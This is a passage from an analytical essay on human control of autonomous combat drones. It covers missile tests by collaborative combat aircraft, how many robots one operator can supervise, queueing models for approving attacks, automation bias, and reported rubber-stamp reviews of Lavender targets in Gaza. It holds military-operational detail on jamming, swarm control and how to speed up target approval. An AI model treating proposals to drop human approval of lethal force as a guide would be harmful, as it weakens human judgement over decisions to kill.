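| Kızılelma (Turkey) | November or December 2025 | Two Gökdoğan missiles, one of them at a target drone | Unclear |
| MQ-28 Ghost Bat (Australia) | 8 December 2025 | One AIM-120, which destroyed a jet-powered target drone | An operator in an E-7A radar aircraft |
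| YFQ-44A (United States) | July 2026 | One inert AIM-120 at a digital target | An operator at an undisclosed location |
| YFQ-42A (United States) | November 2026 | One AIM-120 at a digital target | Unclear, though US rules require a person |

The Australian test is the most useful of these for judging human control. People took part in the important steps, although Boeing, which makes the MQ-28, described the test as an "autonomous weapon engagement" in a release that ASDNews published as *Boeing, RAAF Achieve CCA Missile Fire from MQ-28 Ghost Bat* (2025). By Boeing's account, a crewed F/A-18F tracked the target and shared the data, the MQ-28 moved into position, and an operator in the E-7A gave permission to fire. This semi-autonomous attack was enough to destroy the target.

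The arrangement also gave the operator information from a source other than the drone that would fire. In the Tornado shootdown of 2003, the person who approved the launch saw the machine's mistaken classification. Using a second aircraft's sensors makes it less likely that one faulty sensor will mislead everyone, though it does not guarantee a correct identification. The Australian target was a known drone on a test range, so the crew did not have to identify an unknown aircraft.

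There is less evidence of how European and Chinese aircraft would share work with a pilot. General Atomics plans to build variants of its aircraft in Germany. Airbus announced in 2025 that it would fit its own mission software to the Kratos Valkyrie, the same type flown at Eglin, and offer it to the German air force by 2029. China showed several uncrewed fighter designs at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. It later released footage of its GJ-11 drone flying beside a crewed J-20, but neither the parade nor the footage shows who would approve an attack.

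In *Beyond the buzzwords* (2025), a short paper for the Royal Australian Air Force, Australian officer Keirin Joyce distinguishes remote control, automation and autonomy to clarify what collaborative combat aircraft can do. A person actively controls or oversees a remotely controlled aircraft, such as the Reaper. An automated aircraft follows a script, in which a given condition always leads to the same action. An autonomous aircraft works out for itself how to reach a goal in a complex environment. Joyce thinks that most of what flies today, however impressive, is highly automated rather than autonomous.

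He classes the Ghost Bat, the American CCAs and Kızılelma as semi-autonomous. He also calls them "human-on-the-loop" systems, but if a drone cannot fire until a person approves, the human is in the loop. He thinks affordable combat aircraft that choose their own route and targets and attack without human intervention will probably arrive in the 2040s. He points out that autonomous cars took 43 years to get from a Japanese laboratory to taxi service in Arizona.

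Joyce's forecast is about an aircraft that can solve problems in a complicated fight at a price an air force can afford. Full autonomy in selecting targets requires much less. Harpy follows a fairly simple script, and it already selects and attacks radars by itself. An air force could remove the permission step from a CCA long before the 2040s, and the result would be a fully autonomous weapon that performs poorly.

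### Depending on a nearby pilot

Putting the controller in a nearby fighter largely solves signal delay. The remaining problems are the quality of the link and whether the pilot has attention to spare.

Distance alone rarely breaks the link between two aircraft at high altitude. If both fly at 12,000 metres, the radio horizon is about 4.12 × (√12,000 + √12,000) ≈ 900 km away. Jamming limits the range more. In the earlier example of a fighter 50 km from its drone and a powerful jammer 25 km from the drone, good antennas and frequency hopping reduced the ratio of noise to signal to 0.04. If the fighter stays 200 km from the drone, the ratio is 16 times higher, or 0.64. If the drone then flies to within 12.5 km of the jammer, the ratio rises to about 2.6. The pilot can improve the link by flying closer to the drone, but this also brings the pilot closer to the enemy, a risk the drone is partly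 meant to reduce.

Browne and colleagues, four serving Air Force officers, regard this kind of control as a retreat. In early 2023, they recall, Air Force leaders wanted CCAs that could operate "untethered" because an enemy would jam the links. By late 2024, the leaders wanted tight control from nearby aircraft. The officers think this gives up the main expected advantage of autonomy, the ability to operate independently when communications fail. One of the four, Michael Byrnes, imagined in 2014 a machine that no human pilot could beat.

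They also warn that the arrangement makes the pilot's aircraft a more valuable target. An enemy who shoots down a fighter that controls four drones may remove five aircraft from the battle. This objection is serious if only that pilot can give the drones orders, but much less so if another operator can take over within seconds. The US services want their crews to be able to pass drones to one another, according to *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026). In August 2026 the Air Force also tested portable command posts on the ground. A person there could approve a long-range shot over a satellite link, though that link would also need protection from jamming.

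They also worry that a pilot in combat already has too much to do to control drones from the cockpit. The Air Force largely agrees. In December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition officer, said the service still had to find a way to avoid "drowning people in the data". If the pilot constantly has to correct the mission software, the drone may take more attention than its help is worth.

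Browne and colleagues' deeper objection is that the software cannot understand a battle well enough, whoever supervises it. They give three reasons.

The first is perception. Cockpit displays sometimes show friends as enemies, or aircraft where there are none, and pilots learn to notice when the picture makes no sense. Tests often leave out this difficulty. When Kendall flew in the X-62A in 2024, the Air Force announced that nobody had touched the controls throughout the flight. The officers found that the software had flown only parts of the flight, and that the opposing aircraft had continuously transmitted its position. The Air Force corrected its announcement after they asked about it.

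The second reason is a lack of data. American pilots have shot down few crewed aircraft in recent decades (the officers cite cases from 1999 and 2017), and simulations contain only what their designers thought of. A small change of setting can make a trained program less accurate. In a study the officers cite, the accuracy of a program for detecting breast cancer fell from 93 to 70 per cent when researchers tried it on data from another hospital.

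The third is deception. In another study, subtle changes to radar images caused recognition programs to misclassify military vehicles up to 64 per cent of the time. Such programs may report high confidence when they are wrong, so a pilot who sees only the program's conclusion would get no warning of the error.

These are good reasons to doubt that a CCA can be trusted to identify an enemy. But the officers' evidence does not establish their stronger claim that the problems are closer to "insurmountable barriers" than to technical hurdles. Part of that evidence is a comparison with self-driving cars. They wrote in 2025 that Waymo had yet to deploy fully autonomous vehicles successfully, but its taxis had been carrying passengers without a driver in Arizona since 2020. The comparison still has some merit, because a jet in combat cannot stop when its software can't interpret a situation, as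 a taxi usually can.

The argument made by Browne and colleagues also gives little support to full autonomy. If software gets the situation in battle wrong, removing the pilot who might catch the error makes the weapon more dangerous and probably less effective. They conclude that the Air Force should keep investing in crewed fighters, better links and better ways to control drones. They would buy only as many early CCAs as realistic trials require, and would keep more autonomous aircraft in research until they had been shown to work despite jamming, deception and poor information. The Air Force ordered production a year later.

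The officers also question the choice of air combat as the first mission, since reconnaissance and transport would be technically easier. Kreuzer argues that military targets are easiest to recognise in the air, which is a reason to start with air combat. It may be a hard mission to learn on, but a mistake over a town would probably kill more bystanders.

Sending jammed CCAs home is the biggest drawback of the compromise. Kendall himself said it "takes them out of the fight". The Air Force could reduce this loss while still requiring human approval by letting a CCA finish an attack that its pilot approved before the link failed.

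## How many robots one person can supervise

The number of robots that one person can supervise has ranged from about one to more than 170 in experiments. It depends mainly on how long each robot can manage alone and on whether an order goes to one robot or to many. A fighter pilot has little attention to spare for one uncrewed jet, and less for each of several. Although the limit isn't fixed, advocates of full autonomy expect the same shortage of attention everywhere once armed robots far outnumber their operators.

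### Neglect time and interaction time

Suppose one person operates several ground robots searching a village. Each robot works well for 60 seconds after an order, then gets stuck or runs out of instructions, and the operator needs 10 seconds to get it going again. The operator can attend to six other robots before the first needs attention again, so one person can handle at most seven without making any robot wait.

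The 60 seconds are the robot's neglect time (NT), which is how long it performs acceptably without attention. The 10 seconds are the interaction time (IT), which is how long the operator must attend to it before leaving it alone again. Fan-out (FO), the number of robots one person can operate at an acceptable level of performance, is then:

FO = NT ÷ IT + 1 = 60 ÷ 10 + 1 = 7

Olsen and Goodrich reached this formula in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003) by asking what share of a person's time one robot takes up. In the example, it is 10 seconds out of every 70, or one seventh, so seven robots take up all of the person's time. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues extended the idea in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (2005) to work out how operators could use the time that a robot leaves free.

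A robot's performance tends to decline after its last order. Neglect time is how long the operator can leave it alone before performance falls below an acceptable level, so it depends on where someone sets that level. A few idle seconds hardly matter for a robot mapping a field but could be fatal for a fighter aircraft.

A long neglect time is also not always a good sign. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot can be left alone for longer if it drives more slowly, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. They also imagine a robot with better software. It reasons well by itself but takes its orders as statements in formal logic, and writing those could take the operator more time than the robot's independence saves.

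### Robots that have to wait

The formula assumes that robots need help one at a time and that the operator notices immediately. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, dropped this assumption by adding wait time (WT), the time a robot spends needing attention before it gets any:

FO = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1

If each robot in the village waits 20 seconds, fan-out falls from 7 to 60 ÷ (10 + 20) + 1 = 3.

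A robot may wait because the operator is busy with another one or has not noticed the problem. To find out how much these delays matter, Cummings and Mitchell had twelve people each supervise four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Nine of the twelve had some experience as pilots, but none had operated drones in service. The drones flew themselves. The operators changed routes when something unexpected happened and, with most versions of the software, armed and fired the weapons.

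Including the waits cut the predicted fan-out by 36 to 67 per cent. Problems that operators had not noticed caused 63 per cent of the waiting when the workload was low and 72 per cent when it was high. Some operators forgot to fire and left a drone circling over its target, and others let one fly into a danger area.

The smallest reduction, 36 per cent, came with the most automated software, which fired unless the operator vetoed the attack within 30 seconds. So even with a human on the loop, drones waited for a person to notice something. Another version highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested schedule changes, but its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they neglected the drones. Only three people used each version, so the ranking of the four is unreliable, but the general finding is useful. An operator who misses problems needs better alerts. Letting the drones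 choose targets would not fix a route that leads into a danger area.

Combat will probably lengthen the waits. If all seven robots in the village come under fire at once, the operator reaches the last one after 60 seconds, and the average wait is 30 seconds. An enemy has good reason to attack this way. The robots also stop being independent, because when one is destroyed, others may need new orders to cover its area.

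Even without an enemy, seven robots are too many because they keep the operator busy all the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance became significantly worse once people were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Seventy per cent of seven is 4.9, so the operator could comfortably handle four. In a fight, neglect time would probably fall because situations change faster, and interaction time would rise because decisions are harder. If neglect time were 30 seconds and interaction time were 20, fan-out would be only 2.5, before counting any time the robots spend waiting for the operator.

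### Experiments with one order per robot

In *Fan-out*, a 2004 paper also from Brigham Young University, Olsen and Wood tested the idea with races. Eight people at a time, each with 18 simulated robots and identical computers, competed to be the first to find ten targets in a maze. The researchers offered cash prizes because earlier paid volunteers had not tried very hard.

The robots came in three types. The simple robot drove straight towards the point its operator had marked and stopped at the first obstacle. The bouncing robot could get round small obstacles but became trapped in dead ends. The planning robot detected nearby obstacles and calculated the shortest way past them. Olsen and Wood estimated fan-out by counting how many robots were making progress on average:

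| Maze | Simple robot | Bouncing robot | Planning robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% obstacles | 1.46 | 2.94 | 5.11 |
| 22% obstacles | 1.84 | 3.36 | 9.09 |
| 35% obstacles, on a smaller display | 1.12 | 2.47 | 3.97 |

In each maze, replacing the simple robot with the planning robot raised fan-out by a factor of 3.5 to 5, entirely because the planning robot could find a way round obstacles. The gap between the first and second rows is nearly as important for military use, since the number of robots per person rose from 5 to 9 in the easier maze with the same robot and controls. When the simple robots drove three times as fast, fan-out fell from 2.54 to 0.89, so a person could not keep even one of them moving all the time.

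Olsen and Wood did not find a number of robots beyond which adding more brings diminishing returns. They mention such a plateau, between 4 and 12 robots, only as a hypothesis, and explain that testing it would take too many trials. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (Becker, Ertel and McLurkin, 2014) mistakenly credits their study with finding one at about eight robots. Eight is within the range of Olsen and Wood's results, but those results do not establish it as a human limit.

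Other experiments have produced quite different numbers. *Plan or not* (2014) reports a fan-out of only 2.30 in a simulated search-and-rescue task when the robot could plan, and 1.66 when it could not. Cummings and Mitchell cite earlier simulations in which people controlled one to twelve aircraft, or one to eight ground vehicles, with various amounts of automation.

Olsen and Wood's simulated robots never crashed or fell into holes, which made them easier to trust than real ones. Even so, people often intervened before a robot needed help, because they saw a dead end coming or doubted that the robot would cope. Operators will presumably watch an armed robot they distrust even more closely, which would keep fan-out low however capable the software is.

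### One order for many robots

So far each robot has needed its own order. Now suppose the operator in the village can send one order, such as "search these four streets", to 20 robots. If the order still takes 10 seconds, the interaction time per robot is half a second:

FO = 60 ÷ 0.5 + 1 = 121

Counting in groups may be easier. The operator can look after seven groups of 20, or 140 robots, because six groups work while the seventh receives its order. The formula gives a lower total because it counts only one robot as receiving attention instead of 20, but both methods have 120 robots working at any moment. If every group has to wait 20 seconds for attention, the limit falls to three groups, or 60 robots, which is still twenty times as many as one person could handle individually with the same delay.

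The calculation works only if the robots can divide up the streets themselves. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) explains that an operator's effort grows in proportion to the number of robots when the robots work independently, and can grow faster when the operator has to coordinate them. In the paper's example, two robots push a box by its corners, and the operator has to keep switching between them to stop the box from turning, which is more work than driving two robots on separate tasks.

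Becker and colleagues tested an extreme form of group control in an online game that people played more than 11,000 times. Players steered up to 500 simulated robots, which all received the same command, to push an object through a maze. Players were fastest with about 130 robots. In a related game, they did better when they saw only the group's average position and spread than when they saw every robot. This is good evidence that an operator can treat a crowd as one object, but it is less relevant to a battle, where robots in the same group may need to do different things.

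The size of the group still matters when a single command controls all the robots. Kaduk, Cavdan and colleagues (2024), in *From One to Many*, asked 18 people to keep small robots inside a marked area of about 2 by 2 metres, using one button that made all the moving robots turn. The number of moving robots varied from 1 to 15. People generally found the task harder when more robots were moving, although some differences, such as that between 11 and 13, were too small to be clear.

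### The OFFSET exercises

The best test of group control with real machines is DARPA's OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics programme (OFFSET), which held six field exercises in mock towns at US military training sites. Two industrial teams, led by Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman, built swarms of small drones and wheeled robots that searched buildings and looked for a high-value target. Advocates of full autonomy cite an August 2020 exercise south of Seattle, which was almost certainly one of the six.

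*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes how the Raytheon team's commander worked. Before a mission, the team wrote a plan in several phases and rehearsed it in simulation. The commander then wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town with icons for the robots. The commander could start a phase of the plan or give a new order, such as surveying a building. Software chose suitable robots nearby, and each robot found its own route. When a drone's battery ran low, another could take its place automatically.

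In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Julie Adams, who studied the commanders' workload, compares a commander to a quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments. She says no one person could drive that many vehicles individually.

At the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, the team used sensors to record physical signs of effort in its two commanders, and an algorithm turned the readings into estimates of workload. The commanders often crossed the threshold for overload, usually for a few minutes at a time, but completed their missions. Only 3.2 per cent of the 12,181 usable estimates showed overload, which is about two minutes in every hour if the estimates were evenly spaced.

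Northrop Grumman's team reported that one person controlled even more vehicles in the same exercise, 174 in total, with 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. That person had a support team with five roles. If one person filled each role, there were about 29 vehicles per person, counting the operator. Taranta and colleagues also mention an earlier project in which two people controlled 50 drones, or 25 each, so group control had already reached numbers well above those in the maze races.

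The suggestion that a swarm may raise mission effectiveness "by several orders of magnitude" is overstated. Going from one vehicle per soldier to 150 increases the number of vehicles by about two orders of magnitude, and 150 cheap robots don't necessarily get 150 times as much done.

The exercises were also easier than a battle. Objects carried printed tags that stood for civilians, enemies or bombs, so a robot only had to read a tag and look up its meaning. A "neutralised" robot could go to a medic and return to the mission. The commander sat near the town with a fast, reliable link to the control system, although individual vehicles sometimes lost contact behind buildings. Both commanders knew the system well. OFFSET is strong evidence that one trained person can direct the movements and searches of more than 100 robots, but much weaker evidence about directing a swarm that is under fire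 and cannot tell soldiers from residents.

### When the swarm changes size

A swarm in combat may lose five robots in a minute or receive ten replacements. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested how people cope with such changes. They recruited 34 people online and showed them seven-second clips of 4 to 24 drones flying across a map. The drones were in four colours, and one colour vanished partway through each clip. After each clip, people said which colour had vanished and rated their mental workload from 1 to 7.

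One group of 16 people saw the number of drones stay the same or change by two between clips. The changes had little effect on their accuracy. But people tended to report a higher workload after a decrease than when the number had stayed the same, as though some of the earlier strain remained. After an increase, they tended to report a lower workload than when the number had stayed the same.

The other 18 people saw larger changes. When the number changed by eight or more, accuracy generally fell after an increase and improved slightly after a decrease, while the lingering effects on workload faded. Some people described sudden large increases as stressful or said they panicked.

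This suggests that a commander should receive reinforcements a few at a time, if possible. But the study tested only monitoring, and Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that software could do most of that in practice. A computer can notice a missing drone at once, for example. It is harder for a person to decide what the remaining drones should do, and nobody in the study had to do that, give an order, plan a route or decide on an attack.

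### Three to eight drones per pilot

Unlike fighter pilots, OFFSET's commanders did not have to fly an aircraft while supervising robots. Lieutenant General Cropsey, who warned in December 2026 about drowning people in data, also said that operators' mental workload was already "literally overwhelming" their ability to do everything the Air Force needs. According to Trevithick, Cropsey was speaking about military operators in general before he turned to collaborative combat aircraft. Cropsey wants a control system that, like a mobile phone, is very complex inside but simple to use.

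Past proposals ranged from three to eight drones per crewed fighter. It is not clear how many the Air Force now expects one person to manage, but the fan-out formula can show what each proposal would require of the drones.

Suppose a pilot can spend a quarter of their time on the drones, and each order takes 5 seconds. Three drones with separate orders need 15 seconds of attention per round. That has to fit into a quarter of the pilot's time, so a round lasts 60 seconds, and each drone has to manage alone for 55 of them. The same calculation for eight drones, and for drones that take orders in groups of up to four, gives these neglect times:

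| Drones | Separate orders | One order per group |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55 s | 15 s |
| 8 | 155 s | 35 s |

The pilot in the earlier example of combat beyond visual range had 67 seconds between detecting an enemy and having to fire. If one pilot controlled eight drones separately, each drone would have to go more than twice that long without a new order, so it would have to handle most of an engagement by itself. If the pilot controlled them as two groups of four, they would have to go only 35 seconds between orders. Existing mission software might be able to operate the drones for that long on an order such as "guard this area", although none of the American flights so far has shown one pilot controlling eight drones.

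The table assumes that the pilot's workload is steady. A pilot evading a missile may have no time for the drones for half a minute, so pilots need some spare capacity. Requests for permission to fire also take time, and they are most likely to arrive when the pilot is busiest.

### Drones per operator in Ukraine

Combat in Ukraine has so far involved far fewer robots per person than OFFSET. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with 117 small drones smuggled close to the bases in trucks. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that a corresponding number of operators took part, which means roughly one person per drone. The drones did not take orders as a group, so the attack was not a swarm in the sense used here.

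Software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer lets drones coordinate the timing of their strikes with one another. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that one unit had used it in combat more than 100 times, usually with three drones, and that others had used up to eight. A mission took three people instead of nine.

That is a threefold reduction in people, but the ratio is still only one drone per person in the usual case and fewer than three per person in the largest. Some work, such as planning, takes a person's time no matter how many drones fly. Drones that coordinate among themselves when each one strikes are not fully autonomous if the crew picked the targets.

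### What group control requires

The argument from numbers is right about robots that a person must operate individually. Better software can raise the number one person can operate from two to nine, but not to the hundreds that advocates expect, and combat would probably lower it again. A person who commands robots in groups can supervise many more, if the robots can handle most of their problems themselves.

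How much independence the robots need depends on how often each one needs individual help. Suppose 120 robots work in groups, and each has a problem every 20 minutes that takes the operator 10 seconds to fix. The fixes take up the full 20 minutes, so the operator has no time left to command anything. If each robot needs help only once an hour, the fixes take a third of the operator's time. A designer who wants one person to command 120 robots therefore has to automate tasks such as avoiding collisions, replacing a drone with a low battery and finding another way round a blocked street.

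Group control also makes mistakes larger. An operator who sends one robot to the wrong building can usually correct the error before it matters much, but the same mistake in a group order sends 20 robots there. Showing only the group's average position may make the group easier to steer, but it may also hide a robot that has strayed.

None of this work requires a robot to choose what to attack. Twenty drones that search a valley under one order can be very useful even if they only find three possible missile launchers and show them to a person. This contradicts the premise that a robot must either have an operator's constant attention or attack by itself to be useful. But one person may not be able to judge all the targets that a large swarm finds.

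OFFSET did not settle that. When a robot recognised a tag, software looked up the object and triggered the necessary response, and some robots carried simulated anti-personnel weapons. Adams and colleagues do not describe a separate approval for each encounter, so at least some were probably pre-authorised, fully autonomous attacks. But the commander's ability to direct 100 robots did not depend on that autonomy. The team could have programmed the robots to stop at every enemy tag and ask for approval, and the extra work would have depended on the number of enemies found, not the number of robots searching.

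## Whether people can approve every attack

One person can direct the movements of more than a hundred robots, as OFFSET showed, but approving their attacks takes a separate judgement for each target. If two drones searching a street under the same order find two different vans, someone has to decide whether to attack each one.

The amount of work therefore depends on how many targets the swarm finds. Two hundred drones over an empty sea would produce no requests, while ten drones over a convoy of 60 trucks could produce 60, or more if the software counts a truck twice when two drones detect it.

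### How many people it takes

Suppose 100 drones each propose a target every ten minutes, for a total of ten requests a minute. If a person needs 30 seconds to look at the picture, check for civilians and friendly troops, and answer, each minute's requests take five minutes to review. That would keep five people fully occupied, and 1,000 drones would need 50 people.

In practice five people are too few for 100 drones, because requests arrive unevenly and a reviewer with no spare time can never catch up. The simplest queue model has one reviewer, requests that arrive at random and reviews of varying length. It gives:

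mean time to clear a request = review time ÷ (1 − share of time busy)

For a 30-second review, the results are:

| Share of time busy | Mean time to clear a request |
|---|---|
| 50% | 60 s |
| 80% | 150 s |
| 90% | 300 s |
| 95% | 600 s |

At 90 per cent, a request waits an average of 270 seconds for a review that takes an average of 30 seconds. The model may overstate the delay a little, since the mean would be 165 seconds if every review took exactly 30 seconds. Either figure is far too long for the pilot in the earlier example, who had 67 seconds between detecting an enemy and having to fire.

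A shared queue shortens the wait. If six reviewers each handle requests from a sixth of the 100 drones, each is busy 83 per cent of the time and a request takes 180 seconds on average. If all six take the next request from a common queue, the average falls to about 48 seconds, because no reviewer sits idle while a request is waiting. Adding a seventh reviewer reduces it to about 35 seconds.

Seven people could still fall behind when many requests arrive at once. If the swarm finds an enemy camp and sends 30 requests together, the seven need two and a half minutes to answer them all.

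On the other hand, ammunition limits the number of attacks. Many small attack drones destroy themselves when they hit, so 100 of them can attack at most 100 times. If people reject half of the proposed attacks, the swarm produces 200 requests, which seven reviewers can clear in about a quarter of an hour at 30 seconds per decision. General Murray asked whether a person could make 100 individual decisions. At this pace, one person would need 50 minutes and seven people would need seven and a half. That may be quick enough for attacking 100 parked vehicles, though it is far too slow for stopping 100 incoming missiles.

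### Ways to lighten the load

Adding reviewers changes the least, because a person still sees every target before the attack. The weapon is therefore semi-autonomous and the human is in the loop. The reviewers do not have to be pilots or sit near the front. Ten requests a minute, each with a 12-kilobyte picture, need a link of only 16 kilobits a second. But if seven reviewers divide the pictures equally, they may not notice that all the "military trucks" are coming from the same village market.

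Software can also reduce the number of people needed to prepare a decision. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, which combines sensor data and marks possible targets. With it, 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000. This reduction applies to the whole process of finding and assessing targets, so it does not show that anyone can judge the final picture a hundred times faster.

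Ranking requests by urgency gets the urgent ones answered sooner. Say one reviewer is busy 90 per cent of the time and a fifth of the requests are urgent, such as a launcher that is raising its missile. If the reviewer always takes urgent requests next, those are answered in 63 seconds on average and the rest in 359. A person still sees each target before the attack, but a truck at 60 km/h covers six kilometres in 359 seconds, so the reviewer needs a fresh picture. The ranking also depends on how the software classifies each target. If it mistakes the launcher for a crane, the request may never reach the reviewer.

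Ranking becomes full autonomy if the drones may attack whenever nobody answers in time. The most automated software in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment worked this way, giving operators 30 seconds to veto. If one person faced all ten requests a minute under such a rule, they could look at only two, and the other eight attacks would go ahead unseen, even though a human would nominally be on the loop for all ten.

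Approving targets in batches saves time only on the checks that the targets share. Suppose a reviewer spends 20 of the 30 seconds checking where friendly troops are and what the rules allow in that area, and the other 10 looking at the picture. Twenty targets in the same area then take 20 + (20 × 10) = 220 seconds instead of 600. At that pace, two people could just about keep up with 100 drones, although each batch would take two minutes to fill. A reviewer who glances at a page of 20 targets for 30 seconds and presses "approve all" spends 1.5 seconds on each target.

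A weapon remains semi-autonomous when a person approves a batch of targets at once, as long as the batch is a specific group, such as twelve trucks the person has seen driving together. The person does not have to examine each truck. An order to attack "all trucks on this road" makes the weapon fully autonomous. One test is whether a truck that arrives after the approval could become a target.

Staff under pressure may become careless when they approve requests in batches. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, predicts that people in systems running at machine speed will bundle decisions to relieve bottlenecks. This is only a forecast, but it seems plausible for someone with 30 requests on the screen.

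If a commander authorises attacks in advance, the drones don't have to wait for approval of each one, but they are then fully autonomous. The commander sets the type of target, the area and the time, and so knows what kind of object the drones will attack and roughly what surrounds it, but has not seen the object itself.

The limits still matter. In the earlier example, software that mistook one truck in a thousand for a missile launcher would wrongly mark about four of the 4,000 civilian trucks in a region. If the commander restricts the order to one valley with 40 trucks, the expected number of wrong attacks falls to 0.04, or one for every 25 such orders. If the commander signs the same order for 100 similar valleys, the expected number rises to four again. A short time limit also helps, since a commander who has just studied pictures of the valley knows more about the next ten minutes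 than about the next six hours.

With pre-authorisation, people make their decisions earlier and further from the target. *Losing the Loop*, from the US National Defense University's Institute for National Strategic Studies (INSS), argues that as systems become more autonomous, human authority has most influence during design, programming and authorisation. This spreads authority among designers, commanders and operators, making it less clear who is responsible for the outcome. In the valley, the error might come from the programmer who trained the software, the commander who drew the area too wide or the operator who launched an hour late.

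### How readily people accept machine advice

All these calculations assume that review is useful. But a reviewer may rely too much on the machine's advice, a habit psychologists call automation bias, and approve its mistakes with little scrutiny.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice that they believed came from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

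People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25 per cent among those with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. People were also about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answers in the harder rounds. The advice was right or wrong at random, so these figures measure how readily people followed it, not how often it misled them.

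Kahn and her co-authors came closer to measuring mistakes. They gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. When the picture showed enough to reveal that the AI's advice was wrong, cadets switched to the wrong answer in 8.3 per cent of rounds (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and the public in 18.2 per cent (15.0 to 21.3). These figures are adjusted for differences such as age, sex and skill at the task. Cadets also switched more often when the instructions described the adviser as well tested, but this description made almost no difference to the public.

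The cadets' training may explain this, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but the two groups differed in other ways. In practice rounds, the cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly and the public 52 per cent. The public did barely better than chance, so they had good reason to take advice. The cadets also took the test three years after the public did, when AI tools were more familiar.

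Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which they treat as excessive distrust. That figure is hard to interpret because only about half of the advice was correct, so it would mean that people rejected about nine out of ten correct suggestions. It probably includes many people who kept an answer that was already right. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

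Reviewers who make mistakes can still prevent many wrong attacks. Suppose the 100 drones propose 600 attacks in an hour, and 60 of those are wrong. If reviewers miss 8.3 per cent of the errors, about five wrong attacks go ahead. If they miss 18.2 per cent, about eleven do, and with no real review, all 60 do.

Real reviewers would probably do worse, though, because the experiment made independent judgement unusually easy. Participants had to give their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas a screen with a marked target and an "approve" button encourages agreement. The advice was also wrong about half the time, which gave people a reason to stay alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people accept more bad advice from a consistently accurate system than from one whose accuracy varies. A reviewer who has just approved 200 correct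 proposals may therefore barely look at the next one.

The reviewer also needs information that could expose the error. Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins* argues that oversight may be illusory when people rely on the same inputs as the machine, as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did.

### Reviews in Gaza

In April 2024, the Israeli news sites +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. +972 Magazine based its account on six Israeli intelligence officers. One of them said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" for the machine's decisions, according to Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), which reproduces part of the report. The same officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male.

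The officers said that the list held as many as 37,000 people at one point and that the army knew Lavender was only 90 per cent accurate. Fortune (2024) relayed these claims but could not verify them, and the original report does not name any of the officers.

The Israeli military disputes this account of its reviews. In a reply quoted in The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*, it says analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the definitions in international law. Kahn and colleagues also think reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. Citing a Washington Post article from December 2024, they say the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. However, the rule does not show how long analysts spent on each target, and six officers' accounts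 cannot establish what happened in every unit.

If the officers' account is accurate, their check that a target was a man could not have caught the most important mistakes. With 90 per cent accuracy, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list would not have been militants. The check would have revealed a woman whom the system had marked by mistake, but not a male ambulance driver.

The number of targets also probably did not make such short reviews necessary, and the army largely chose the pace. If 50 analysts had spent half an hour on each of 37,000 people, they would have finished in about 46 eight-hour days, although The Conversation repeats an Israeli intelligence source's claim that human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all". At 20 seconds each, one analyst could get through the list in 206 hours. The army would have missed some opportunities to attack during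 longer reviews, but the targets were mostly people it expected to find at home, according to +972, and not missiles seconds from impact.

Lavender was not a weapon, and people authorised the bombings, so there was a "human in the loop" in the usual sense of the phrase. A weakness of the phrase is that it applies whether the reviews took 20 seconds or half an hour.

### Dropping the approval or slowing the attacks

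Some people conclude that approval without judgement only adds delay, so armed forces might as well drop it. NATO Allied Command Transformation, which develops the alliance's future ways of fighting, calls the delay between information and decision the greatest vulnerability when drone swarms and missile salvos threaten to overwhelm commanders. The Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC), a military think tank in Germany that advises NATO, goes further. Its paper *Redesigning NATO’s Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict* calls for training commanders, lawyers and politicians to be comfortable with limited, "and sometimes no", direct human involvement in lethal force. This would apply to fast, local fighting, while strategic targeting would stay under central control.

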